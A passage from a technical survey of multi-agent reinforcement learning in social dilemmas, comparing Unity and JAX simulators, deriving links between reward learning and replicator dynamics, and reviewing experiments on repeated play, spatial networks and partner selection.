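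A successor contest in 2024 used agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some of them did moderately well at negotiation but had trouble persuading others or enforcing norms.

### What DeepMind had to add to Unity

DeepMind has used Unity for research too. Ward, Bolt and colleagues (2020), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, wanted more varied tasks than they could build with DeepMind Lab, an older platform with simple physics and only a first-person view. They wrote their own software around Unity instead of using ML-Agents, because they wanted to keep the games entirely separate from the agents. Their main additions were:

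- A fixed time step. Unity normally changes how much simulated time passes per frame to keep up with the clock, so the physics becomes coarser when the computer is busy. Ward and colleagues set each frame to 33 milliseconds.
- A scheduler that decides when simulated time may advance, so that the actions of several agents take effect at a definite point between updates.
- A separation between an agent's body and its task. The task sets the reward and the end of an episode, so one scene can serve several experiments.
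- Containers, which package a game with all the software it needs, so that other researchers can run the same version.
- Image rendering on machines that have no display.

The example studies that Ward and colleagues list cover construction, exploration, memory and navigation, but not social dilemmas. In 2020, DeepMind also released a two-dimensional engine for research with several agents, and Melting Pot runs on it. Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020) argue in *DeepMind Lab2D* that two-dimensional worlds are easier to build and understand and lose "very little, if any" expressiveness. Their engine ran a two-player game with images at 250,000 frames per second on one CPU core. Ward and colleagues' Unity test game, also with images, ran at 445 frames per second without a GPU. The games and processors differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

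### What a sweep of 200 runs costs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare five conditions, such as five reward schemes, at four values of a parameter, with ten seeds each. That makes 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 training runs. The estimate below uses two published speeds:

- 9,982 frames per second, which Ward and colleagues measured with 16 copies of their Unity game on a desktop with 36 CPU cores and a small GPU
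- 610,000 steps per second, from SocialJax's Clean Up with 4,096 copies on an A100

It uses run lengths of 300 million steps, as in Guo, Shi and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, and, for comparison, 2 million steps, as in the Food Collector configuration from the previous section.

| Steps per run | Steps in total | Unity | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 60 billion | 70 days | 27 hours |
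| 2 million | 400 million | 11 hours | 11 minutes |

These times cover only the simulation, and learning would add to them for both SocialJax and Unity. At the training speed reported for Coins, SocialJax would take up to seven and a half days to run 60 billion steps. Clean Up has more agents and would probably take longer.

The Unity figure also overstates the speed to expect in a social dilemma, because the test game had only one agent. A single copy of that game ran at 1,060 frames per second on the GPU, while Juliani and colleagues measured 9.2 milliseconds per step in four-agent Food Collector, or about 108 steps per second. If the ratio were the same with 16 copies, the 70 days would become almost two years. Leaving out camera images would shorten this.

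The length of a run matters as much as the choice of simulator. A researcher can use a pilot run to find out how long agents must train before their behaviour settles. If they need a few million steps, Unity can handle the whole sweep. If they need hundreds of millions, a researcher who stays with Unity will probably have to run fewer seeds, even though results in games like Clean Up can vary widely between seeds.

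### What a three-dimensional world adds

Unity is worth the trouble when the research question depends on physical details. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, agents guarded rooms with their beams. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents could instead hold a room by standing in the doorway. In a grid, an agent completely blocks a doorway one square wide. In Unity, bodies have width and momentum, so a rival may squeeze past or push the guard aside, and holding the room may take two cooperating agents.

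Cameras matter when a study is about what agents can see of one another. Walls and other agents can hide a free rider from view, and a distant partner takes up only a few pixels. A researcher could test whether agents contribute less where their partners can't see them.

The need for human players is a weaker reason to choose Unity, since Lab2D also lets people and trained agents play in the same game. But Unity would help a study that needs many participants, because according to Juliani and colleagues, developers can release a Unity game on more than 20 platforms, including phones and consoles.

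Faster tools now offer some of what once required a game engine. *Assistax* (2025) describes a JAX physics simulation for robots that assist people. Several agents can train in it for 40 million steps in about 20 minutes. An older simulator took about 8.3 hours, though the paper calls this comparison indicative rather than controlled. *JAXenstein* (2026) presents first-person games that run entirely in JAX, with simplified graphics. In the benchmarks of *Jaxnasium* (2026), games that have a JAX version typically run fastest in it. A researcher would still have to build the social dilemma and measure its payoffs, as in Unity.

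### When physical difficulty hides the dilemma

Realistic movement can make the results harder to interpret. Hitting a moving rival already seems hard to learn in Gathering, and aiming is harder when an agent also has to turn smoothly and control its speed. Agents in a Unity game may leave each other alone because they aim badly, and researchers could then infer little about the incentives from their peaceful behavior.

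As a check, a researcher can train an agent with a direct reward for the action being studied, such as hitting a rival or clearing waste. If the agent still can't learn the action, the game is too hard to use for testing whether agents choose it. If the agent does learn it, the researcher can start the real experiment from the trained policy, as Willis and colleagues did with cleaning.

Unity experiments are also harder to repeat exactly, because the result can depend on the time step as well as on the software versions.

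### How to choose

A grid world is a better choice than Unity when the hypothesis would predict the same result in both, as most hypotheses about rewards, learning rules, group size or patience would. For these, SocialJax is the best starting point if one of its nine worlds has the right kind of dilemma. Melting Pot is better for claims about how agents treat strangers. Researchers should choose between the two before training, because they use different maps and observations, so a policy trained in one won't work directly in the other.

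Unity is the right choice when the prediction depends on bodies, cameras or a large number of human players. Even then, a grid version of the same dilemma is worth building first. If agents cooperate in the grid but not in Unity, the researcher should check whether they can perform the necessary movements before concluding that the three-dimensional world made them more selfish.

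## Is learning from reward the same process as evolution?

In all of these simulators, an agent changes its own policy in response to its own rewards. Evolutionary game theory instead describes a population in which strategies with higher payoffs get copied more. Some simple learning rules still follow the replicator equation, which models this copying, almost exactly. This is one reason to expect trained agents to behave as evolutionary theory predicts, but the match depends on assumptions that most deep reinforcement learning does not meet.

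### A learning rule that follows the replicator equation

The best-known result comes from Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*. They studied a version of a learning model that R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller developed in the 1950s. The agent has a probability for each action and does not estimate values. When the agent takes an action and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, that action's probability moves towards 1 by a fraction αu of the remaining distance, and the probabilities of all other actions shrink by the same fraction.

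For two actions, let x be the probability of cooperating, and let u_C and u_D be the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

- With probability x, the agent cooperates, and x rises by αu_C(1 − x) on average.
- With probability 1 − x, it defects, and x falls by αu_D x on average.

The expected change is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = x\,\alpha u_C(1-x) - (1-x)\,\alpha u_D\,x = \alpha\,x(1-x)(u_C-u_D).$$

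In the replicator equation, the average payoff of a population with two strategies is φ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. Substituting this gives ẋ = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D). This is the same expression apart from α, which only sets the speed.

A single step can differ a lot from this average. Dividing the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. With x = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a partner that cooperates, an agent that cooperates earns 0.75, and x rises to 0.5375. If it defects, it earns 1, and x falls to 0.45. The average of the two is about 0.494, so the expected fall is only 0.006. With a smaller α, the agent needs more steps to cover the same distance, and more of the randomness averages out. Börgers and Sarin proved that as α approaches zero, with time measured in units of 1/α steps, the learner's path converges to the replicator path over any fixed, finite period.

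The restriction to a finite period matters because this rule reinforces every action that brings a reward, including the worse one. Suppose the partner always cooperates and the agent starts at x = 0.9. With α = 0.1, there is about a 25% chance that the agent never defects, because each reward for cooperating makes defection less likely. With α = 0.01, the chance is about one in a million. Ianni (2011) points out that learners of this type may fail to settle on an equilibrium even when every departure from it brings a lower reward.

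### What exploration adds

Many Q-learners choose actions through a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T sets how much the agent explores. With two actions,

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{Q_C - Q_D}{T}.$$

In a game with a single state and no weight on future rewards, each Q value moves towards the average payoff of its action at the rate α(u − Q). The left side of the equation, the log-odds of cooperating, therefore changes at the rate (α/T)[(u_C − u_D) − (Q_C − Q_D)]. The probability x changes x(1 − x) times as fast as its log-odds. With time measured in units of T/α, this gives

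$$\dot x = x(1-x)\left[u_C-u_D - T\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right].$$

*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) derives the same equation. Without the last term, it is the replicator equation. The last term pushes x towards one half, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare strategies. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, u_C − u_D is always −1, so x settles at 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), which is 0.7% cooperation at T = 0.2, 12% at T = 0.5 and 27% at T = 1. An agent that still cooperates 27% of the time may therefore have finished learning, and all of its cooperation may come from exploration.

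The equation is exact only if the agent updates both Q values at the same rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it as an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the action taken. The approximation can be poor. In one of Mintz and Fu's simulations, five agents with T = 0.5 could each give up 1 unit of reward to give every member of the group 0.9, so contributing always lowered an agent's own reward by 0.1. The equation predicts that they contribute 45% of the time, but with a high learning rate and a low discount factor they contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds. Mintz and Fu warn that agents can fix on one action too early when rewards are large relative to the temperature. That may have happened here, because an agent in a group of contributors earns 3.5 a round and has little chance to learn that defecting would earn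 3.6.

### Why policy gradients leave cooperation slowly

Policy-gradient methods also usually get their probabilities from a softmax. In the simplest case, the agent has one parameter θ, the log-odds of cooperating, and its expected payoff is V = x u_C + (1 − x) u_D.

1. A small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so the slope of V with respect to θ is x(1 − x)(u_C − u_D). The learner changes θ at this rate.
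2. The resulting change in θ again changes x by x(1 − x) times as much.

The factor x(1 − x) therefore appears twice:

$$\dot x = \left[x(1-x)\right]^2(u_C-u_D).$$

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, get twice this rate because their agents have a separate parameter for each action. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the two processes compare as follows:

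| Probability of cooperating, x | Replicator, −x(1 − x) | Policy gradient, −[x(1 − x)]² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.0081 |
| 0.99 | −0.0099 | −0.000098 |

Both processes end in defection, but at x = 0.99 the policy gradient moves about a hundred times more slowly. A higher learning rate would speed it up by the same factor at every value of x, so it could match the replicator equation at one value but not at all of them. With the rates in the table, cooperation takes 4.6 units of time to fall from 99% to 50% under the replicator equation and 108 under the policy gradient. A policy-gradient learner that starts out cooperative may therefore still be cooperating when training stops, even if nothing sustains its cooperation.

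*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the extra factor also makes agents slow to adapt when a partner changes. A learner had to match an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When the learner was also given a third action that always lost, the policy-gradient learner's shortfall, compared with always playing tails, grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, a learning rule whose continuous-time limit is the replicator equation.

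Whether a policy-gradient learner follows the replicator equation depends on which gradient it uses. Hennes and colleagues recover the equation by leaving the softmax out of the gradient calculation. The parameter θ then changes at the rate u_C − u_D, and the factor x(1 − x) appears only once. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, has the same effect.

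### When the learning rule decides the outcome

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slower rule only delays the result, but in a game with several equilibria it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán uses a Stag Hunt where two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and a hare hunter always earns 3. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time.

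Suppose agent A starts by hunting stag 90% of the time and agent B 30% of the time. A does better by hunting stag less often, because B is unreliable, while B does better by hunting it more often. The result depends on whether B's rate of hunting stag rises above two thirds before A's falls below it. To apply the replicator equation here, one treats each agent as a separate population.

| | A's initial rate of change | B's initial rate of change | Final result |
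|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −0.099 | +0.147 | both hunt hare |
| Softmax policy gradient | −0.0089 | +0.031 | both hunt stag |

With the same game and starting policies, B at first changes 1.5 times as fast as A under the replicator equation, which is not enough. Under the policy gradient, B changes 3.5 times as fast, because A is close to a pure policy and therefore changes slowly.

*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proved a related result for a class of two-player games that includes the Stag Hunt. It compared the replicator equation with a gradient method that changes the probabilities directly, without a softmax. From random starting points, the gradient method reaches the better equilibrium more often than the replicator equation does only if that equilibrium is also the less risky one. In the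 example above, the better equilibrium is the riskier one, because hunting stag earns 2.5 on average against a partner that chooses at random, while hunting hare earns 3.

Exploration can also determine which equilibrium agents reach. Garrido-Merchán calculated how often agents hunt stag or hare in the same Stag Hunt if one agent at a time revises its choice using a softmax over the current payoffs. At a temperature of 0.5, both agents hunt stag 11.5% of the time and both hunt hare 85% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, the share of time both hunt hare approaches 100%. The agents end up at the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's occasional mistakes, although the other equilibrium has higher payoffs.

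### What breaks the link in deep learning

Learning from reward can behave differently from evolution when the learning steps are large, even in a simple game. In the running Chicken example, the payoff from cooperating exceeds the payoff from defecting by 1 − 2x, so x should settle at one half. Suppose a learner multiplies its odds of cooperating by e raised to η times this difference, where η sets the step size. With η = 1, it moves from 60% cooperation to 55%. With η = 10, it jumps from 60% to 17%, then to 99%, then to less than 1%.

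Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared this learning rule with a model of biological competition and a model of imitation. All three approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With large steps, they behaved differently in congestion games, where an option gives a smaller reward when more players choose it. The biological model still converged, imitation could be stable or chaotic, and the learning rule almost always became chaotic.

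Deep reinforcement learning departs from the equation in several other ways:

- **Many states.** The derivations above have one probability per action. An agent in Gathering has a separate set of probabilities for everything it might see, and the value of firing now depends on what it will do later. Researchers can apply the replicator equation to an empirical payoff matrix, but the equation then describes switches between whole policies, which isn't how a network learns.
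- **Generalisation.** A neural network uses the same parameters for many observations. If an agent learns to fire when apples are scarce, it may also start firing when they are plentiful, even if that earns nothing. In the replicator equation, a strategy spreads only through its own payoff.
- **Replay of old data.** The replicator equation uses payoffs against the current population. A learner with a replay buffer also learns from rewards it earned against earlier versions of its partners.
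- **Memory.** An agent that remembers its partner's last move can learn a rule such as tit-for-tat. The alternatives are then whole rules for responding, and a one-round payoff table no longer gives their payoffs.

### Reward and reproductive success

In the replicator equation, x is the share of a population that plays a strategy, and it grows when players of that strategy leave more copies. When the equation describes a learner, x is the agent's probability of taking an action, and it grows when the action earns more reward. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent's expected reward its "fitness", but stress that this fitness need not measure the ability to reproduce.

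Learning from reward and evolution can favour different behaviour. The guilty agents from the section on changed rewards maximise their own reward by cooperating with a cooperator. But if the number of offspring depends on the original payoffs in our running example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator still earns 4 and cooperating earns 3, so selection would favour an agent without guilt.

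One learner's probabilities and a population's shares can also behave differently even when their averages match. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 policy-gradient learners with random partners in Hawk-Dove, a version of Chicken. A single learner that played against itself settled on a mixed policy. The population moved towards splitting into agents that almost always fought and agents that almost always yielded, although its average probability of fighting matched the single learner's. Each agent's learning slowed as it approached a pure policy.

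Such differences between agents can decide whether cooperation pays. Russell and colleagues studied learners that play two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and keep the same partner only if both cooperate in the first. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. They found that agents learn to cooperate more if

$$b \cdot \text{Var}(x) > 2c,$$

where Var(x) is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and a new partner is as good as the old one, so agents gain nothing by keeping a partner. If half the agents cooperate 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, the variance is about 0.24, and a partner that has just cooperated is worth keeping. With b = 10 and c = 1, cooperation increases in the divided population and declines in the uniform one, although the average is 50% in both.

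### Copying others or learning for oneself

Imitation can also produce the replicator equation if players meet at random in pairs and the one who earned less copies the other with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), so the share of cooperators changes in proportion to x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D). Researchers therefore can't tell, just from behaviour that follows the equation, whether players inherited their strategies, copied them or learned them from their own rewards.

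Reward learning and evolution by imitation lead to different behaviour when players meet only their neighbours. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a defector on a grid with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. The cooperating neighbour, whose other three neighbours also cooperate, earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9. An imitator in the defector's place would copy this richer neighbour and start to cooperate, which would reduce its own earnings to 3. A reward learner that tried both actions would keep defecting, because defecting earns it 7 and cooperating earns it 3. Cooperation can therefore spread through imitation where individual learning would not produce it.

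People seem to use both imitation and reinforcement learning. In the experiments that Zheng and colleagues cite, about 62% of choices fitted imitation, which was especially common where people used a variety of strategies. The other 38% could reflect reinforcement learning, but people may also follow norms or reason about others. Zheng and colleagues also report that people often respond to what others do rather than what others earn, which is usually harder to see. If people imitate common behaviour regardless of its payoff, the derivation above no longer applies.

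### Evolving what agents find rewarding

Some researchers combine the two processes by letting agents learn during their lives while selection changes something about the learners. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* to test whether evolution could produce social preferences like guilt, which earlier researchers had written into the reward by hand.

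The researchers trained a population of 50 agents on Clean Up and Harvest, with five in each game. Each agent's reward was its earnings in the game plus the output of a small "reward network", which took everyone's recent earnings as input. Reinforcement learning trained the policies to maximise this combined reward. Selection copied and mutated the reward networks according to game earnings alone, which were apples minus losses from fining and being fined. Selection also acted on the policies, and a copied policy kept what the original had learned, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

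| Reward network | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 in Clean Up, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | similarly cooperative | no better |
| One per agent, selected by the agent's own earnings | random | no better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by the agent's own earnings | similarly cooperative | very high in both |
| One shared by all five players, selected by the group's earnings | random | about as high |

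Agents learned how to clean or harvest in ways that satisfied a given reward network, while selection spread the reward networks under which this learning led to high earnings. Grouping similar agents wasn't enough without a reward network, and individual reward networks helped little when partners were random, probably because an agent that values others' earnings also helps free riders.

The shared network avoids this problem because all five players have the same reward network, so none of them can gain by having a more selfish one than the others. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that social preferences can evolve if cooperators mostly meet one another or if selection compares whole groups. They did not find the same success when partners were random and selection was based on individual earnings. Their agents also knew exactly what everyone else had earned, which animals and people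 rarely know.

The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find others' earnings rewarding. The networks for Harvest were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped keep others from overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues' hand-written preferences had also worked differently in the two games.

### Selection on how much agents explore

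Mintz and Fu's Q-learners also reproduce and die, but selection acts on a different part of the learner, the temperature T. The agents play public goods games, and at each step every agent has a probability r of dying. Another agent's offspring replaces it, and agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to be the parent. An agent lives for 1/r steps on average, so a low r leaves more time for learning and a high r gives selection more influence.

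Mintz and Fu used a simplified model without randomness to find out which temperatures selection favours. A group contains one mutant with a slightly different temperature, and everyone starts by contributing half the time. The agents learn until their behaviour settles, and the mutant's temperature spreads if the mutant then earns more than a member of a group without mutants. Depending on the game, selection favoured more exploration, less exploration or an intermediate amount. In three-player games where full contribution gave each player 10 before costs, selection favoured more exploration if the payoff from two contributors was above a threshold.

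One possible reason is that the third contribution adds little in such games. A mutant that explores more contributes less reliably, and it gains if the others learn to compensate. Selection for exploration would then favor agents that respond slowly to their own incentives.

In this model, learning determines how much each agent contributes at a given temperature, and selection determines the temperature. Neither process selects directly for cooperation. At very high temperatures, agents contribute about half the time whatever the payoffs, so a population can evolve towards more contributions simply because its members have come to act more randomly.

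## Do learning agents bear out the predictions of evolutionary game theory?

Reward learning and evolution can favour the same behaviour even when they follow different equations. Evolutionary game theory predicts that several conditions help cooperators survive: repeated meetings, local interaction, a choice of partner, punishment, and a high enough return on contributions. Researchers have tested reward learners under each. The learners often cooperate where the theory predicts they will, though sometimes for reasons that have no counterpart in the theory.

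### Repeated play and patience

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be stable if the players value later rewards enough. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, the best response to tit-for-tat is to keep cooperating if the discount factor γ is above c/b. In the running example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, c is 1 and b is 3, so the threshold is one third.

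Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two Q-learners. Each agent sees what both did in the previous round, so its policy comes from a table of eight values, one for each action after each of the four outcomes. The payoffs were R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and P = 0. They varied γ and the learning rate α, ran each combination 50 times and discarded the first 4 million rounds.

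The agents cooperated most when the discount factor γ was high and the learning rate α was low. When both were low, they still cooperated some of the time. When α was high, they defected almost all the time, even at γ = 0.9. Patience therefore increased cooperation, as the theory predicts, but only in agents that changed their estimates slowly.

The cooperative pairs behaved much like players of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. In 1993 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that this strategy outperforms tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations where players make mistakes. So here learning and evolution led to similar strategies as well as similar amounts of cooperation.

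The running example shows why a high learning rate is harmful. Suppose two agents play win-stay, lose-shift with γ = 0.9 and have accurate estimates. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 30 and defecting is worth 29.2. If the partner then explores and defects once, the agent earns 0, and its fresh estimate for cooperating is 25.2. With α = 0.1, the old estimate falls from 30 to 29.5 and the agent still prefers to cooperate, but with α = 0.9 it falls to 25.7 and the agent starts to defect. At any learning rate above about 0.17, a single exploratory defection is enough to make the agent defect.

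Others have found the same pattern in larger populations. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where agents also have reputations, raising α at γ = 0.9 takes the population from high cooperation to full defection, while raising γ increases cooperation. The outcome also depends on the severity of the dilemma. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) follows pairs of agents from every possible combination of starting policies. All pairs end in mutual cooperation when the dilemma is mild and in mutual defection when it is severe. At intermediate severity, the outcome depends on the starting policies.

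### How patient must a learner be?

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, from September 2026, replaces such maps with formulas. It calculates the discounted reward for each action in each situation, assuming that everyone follows a given cooperative policy. If the prescribed action has strictly the highest reward in every situation, the policy is stable under Q-learning with a small learning rate and under a common type of policy-gradient method.

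Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects after mutual cooperation gains c immediately. Both agents defect in the next round, so it loses the b − c it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating is therefore better if γ(b − c) > c. The table gives this condition and two others, with the thresholds for the payoffs used in the simulations.

| Situation | Cooperation is stable if | Threshold for γ in the simulations |
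|---|---|---|
| Same partner, win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Changing partners with reputations | γq > c/b | 0.22 |
| A world that defection degrades | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |

In the second row, q is the probability that an agent can see its partner's reputation. In the third, cooperating gives the partner a benefit of b_A while the world is in a good state and b_B after someone has defected. Mutual cooperation restores the good state. In all three simulations, agents that started as defectors learned to cooperate. But their discount factor of 0.999 was far above the thresholds, so these runs don't test exactly where cooperation breaks down.

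The threshold discount factor for win-stay, lose-shift is one half in the running example and 0.2 with Ding and colleagues' payoffs. Their agents still failed to cooperate at γ = 0.9 when the learning rate α was also 0.9. This does not contradict the formula for the threshold, which assumes a small learning rate, but it means that a patient agent can satisfy the formula and still defect.

Even when cooperation is stable, agents may not reach it. Mutual defection is also stable, and the agents escaped it only because each update relied on a limited sample of rounds, which made their estimates fluctuate. In a one-round Stag Hunt that began with defection, agents switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller samples.

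Tit-for-tat is not stable, because neither agent has a reason to keep playing it. An agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating if γ is above c/b, and by always defecting if γ is below it. But when agents chose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves, the population moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat and then to a more forgiving version of it, the same sequence Nowak and Sigmund found in a 1992 evolutionary model. The population then cycled through several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

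### Why patience had the opposite effect in Gathering

The formulas above assume that defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss. In Gathering, where patient agents attacked more, the loss from attacking comes first. The agents also chose their actions from an image of their surroundings, with no record of a rival's earlier actions, so they had little chance to develop anything like win-stay, lose-shift.

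Gathering is therefore consistent with the theory of repeated games. Patient agents favour whichever behaviour brings more reward later, and in many repeated games that is cooperation. It should also be cooperation in Harvest, where stripping a patch reduces later rewards.

Cooperation may suffer when agents are too patient. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), agents on a grid learn from a mixture of payoff and reputation. Groups of cooperators grow at moderate discount factors (γ) but stop growing when γ is close to 1. The suggested reason is that distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation at the edge of a group.

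### Do neighbours protect cooperators?

When players meet only their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and benefit mainly one another. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, under one rule for copying neighbours, cooperation spreads if b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours. But these clusters grow through imitation, so they may not protect cooperators among agents that learn from rewards.

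On a full grid, learning agents mostly don't bear out the theory's predictions. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) reports that independent Q-learners that know only their own last action and payoff typically end up cooperating very little. Zheng and colleagues report a more specific result by Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) that a grid protected cooperators only when agents interacted and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. This fits the theory, since a cluster can't sustain itself if its members play with one group of agents and learn from another.

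Mangold and colleagues removed agents at random from a grid of 100 by 100 cells and found more cooperation as the grid became emptier. Much of this increase comes from agents being isolated, rather than from distance protecting cooperators. If only 10% of the cells are occupied, about two thirds of the agents have no neighbours. These agents earn nothing whatever they do, so they choose at random and cooperate about half the time.

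Cooperation also never disappeared on the full grid, even with a high temptation to defect, whereas cooperators die out under common imitation rules. The payoffs help explain the difference. Mangold and colleagues used R = 1, T between 1 and 2, and S = P = 0, so an agent surrounded by defectors earns 0 whether it cooperates or not and has no reason to stop cooperating. In the running example, P is greater than S, so the same agent would earn more by defecting.

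They also gave agents other actions. Letting them move to an empty cell made little difference. When agents could only move or copy their most successful neighbour, cooperation vanished in nearly all conditions. It survived mainly among slow-moving agents when about 60% of the cells were occupied, because cooperators could then form clusters. When agents could also stay put and keep their current strategy, cooperation lasted in conditions where it had previously died out. Agents that kept their strategy and agents that copied the best neighbour supported each other.

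### Learning which neighbours to play with

Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let 900 agents on a grid choose which of their four neighbours to play with and whether to cooperate. Each agent had a separate deep Q-network for each of these two choices, and two neighbours played only if both agreed. The payoffs were again R = 1 and S = P = 0, and they ran each condition five times.

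The learning agents cooperated almost fully up to T = 1.2, whereas only 54% cooperated at T = 1.1 in a comparable model with imitation and no choice of neighbours. Cooperation among the learners then fell sharply, from 99% at T = 1.2 to 29% at T = 1.26. At T = 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperating, while cooperation fell to 19% among agents that saw only the current round.

As the theory predicts, the agents learned to favour cooperative neighbours and formed clusters. But they didn't learn from their payoffs alone. Let m be the number of neighbours that make the same choice as the agent. Ignoring remembered payoffs, its learning signal is

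$$U = \frac{(m+1)\,\Pi - (4-m)\,\bar\Pi_{\text{other}}}{5},$$

where Π is its own payoff and Π̄_other is the population's average payoff for the opposite choice. Consider an agent whose four neighbours all cooperate and play with it, in a population where cooperators average 4. With T = 1.2, it earns 4 by cooperating and 4.8 by defecting. Its learning signal, however, is 4 for cooperating and (4.8 − 16)/5 = −2.24 for defecting.

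The formula thus removes the temptation to exploit a cooperative neighbourhood. Ren and Zeng intended it to combine individual and social learning, and it may be a reasonable model of people who compare themselves with others. But the experiment is a weak test of whether selfish learners benefit from a network, because the reward already favours cooperation, as it does in the experiments with inequity aversion. A cleaner test would use the same two networks and train on Π alone.

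### Fewer neighbours and longer paths

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, did train agents on their own payoffs. They placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks, paired them with random neighbours and showed each agent its opponent's last move. Cooperation cost 1 and gave the other agent 5, before rescaling. They generated 100 networks of each of three types:

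- In random networks, any two agents are connected with the same probability. Once that probability was above 20%, most populations ended in complete mutual defection.
- In small-world networks, agents start with four neighbours each, and the experimenter redirects some of the connections at random. More redirection led to more defection.
- In networks with hubs, new agents connect preferentially to agents that already have many connections. More connections per new agent led to more defection.

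In all three types of network, defection was more common when the average path between two agents was short. In small-world networks, for example, mutual defection made up more than 90% of interactions when the average path was shorter than 3 steps, and less than 60% when it was longer than 3.5.

Ohtsuki's condition also predicts that sparse networks help cooperation, but Son and colleagues explain the effect through repeated play. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same opponent, or even the same strategy, twice in a row, so its present move has less influence on what it earns next. This works like a lower discount factor γ. With their payoffs, always cooperating stops being the best response to tit-for-tat when γ falls to 0.2.

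This can't explain the results for small-world networks, where the average number of neighbours stays the same. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths. Alternatively, random connections may break up groups of agents that are all neighbours of one another, which would support the older idea that clusters protect cooperators. Comparing networks with equal path lengths but different amounts of clustering could distinguish between these explanations.

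*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives another reason why sparse networks help cooperation. Agents with fewer neighbours collect fewer samples between updates, so their estimates fluctuate more and they escape mutual defection sooner.

### Choosing a partner

In evolutionary models, letting players choose their partners can sustain cooperation if players can recognise cooperators and if being chosen is valuable. A defector may gain from one meeting but then lose future partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) tested this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using selfish Q-learners and the same payoffs as the running example (3, 0, 4 and 1).

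In each episode every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play one round. All agents can see everyone's last move. One neural network learns to pick partners and another learns to play. With random partners the agents learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice they went through four phases, averaged over 14 runs:

1. At first the agents had not learned to choose well, so nearly all of them learned to defect.
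2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners who had just cooperated, and exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents defected against partners who had defected before. Exploitation became less profitable, and mutual cooperation increased.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions were cooperative, and most agents played tit-for-tat.

A rough calculation shows why an agent benefits from a record of cooperating. If everyone picks partners who have cooperated, a cooperator plays about two rounds per episode, one with the partner it picks and one with an agent that picks it. It earns 6 from these rounds if everyone cooperates. An agent known to have defected plays only the round it starts, which earns it at most 4, or 1 if its partner retaliates.

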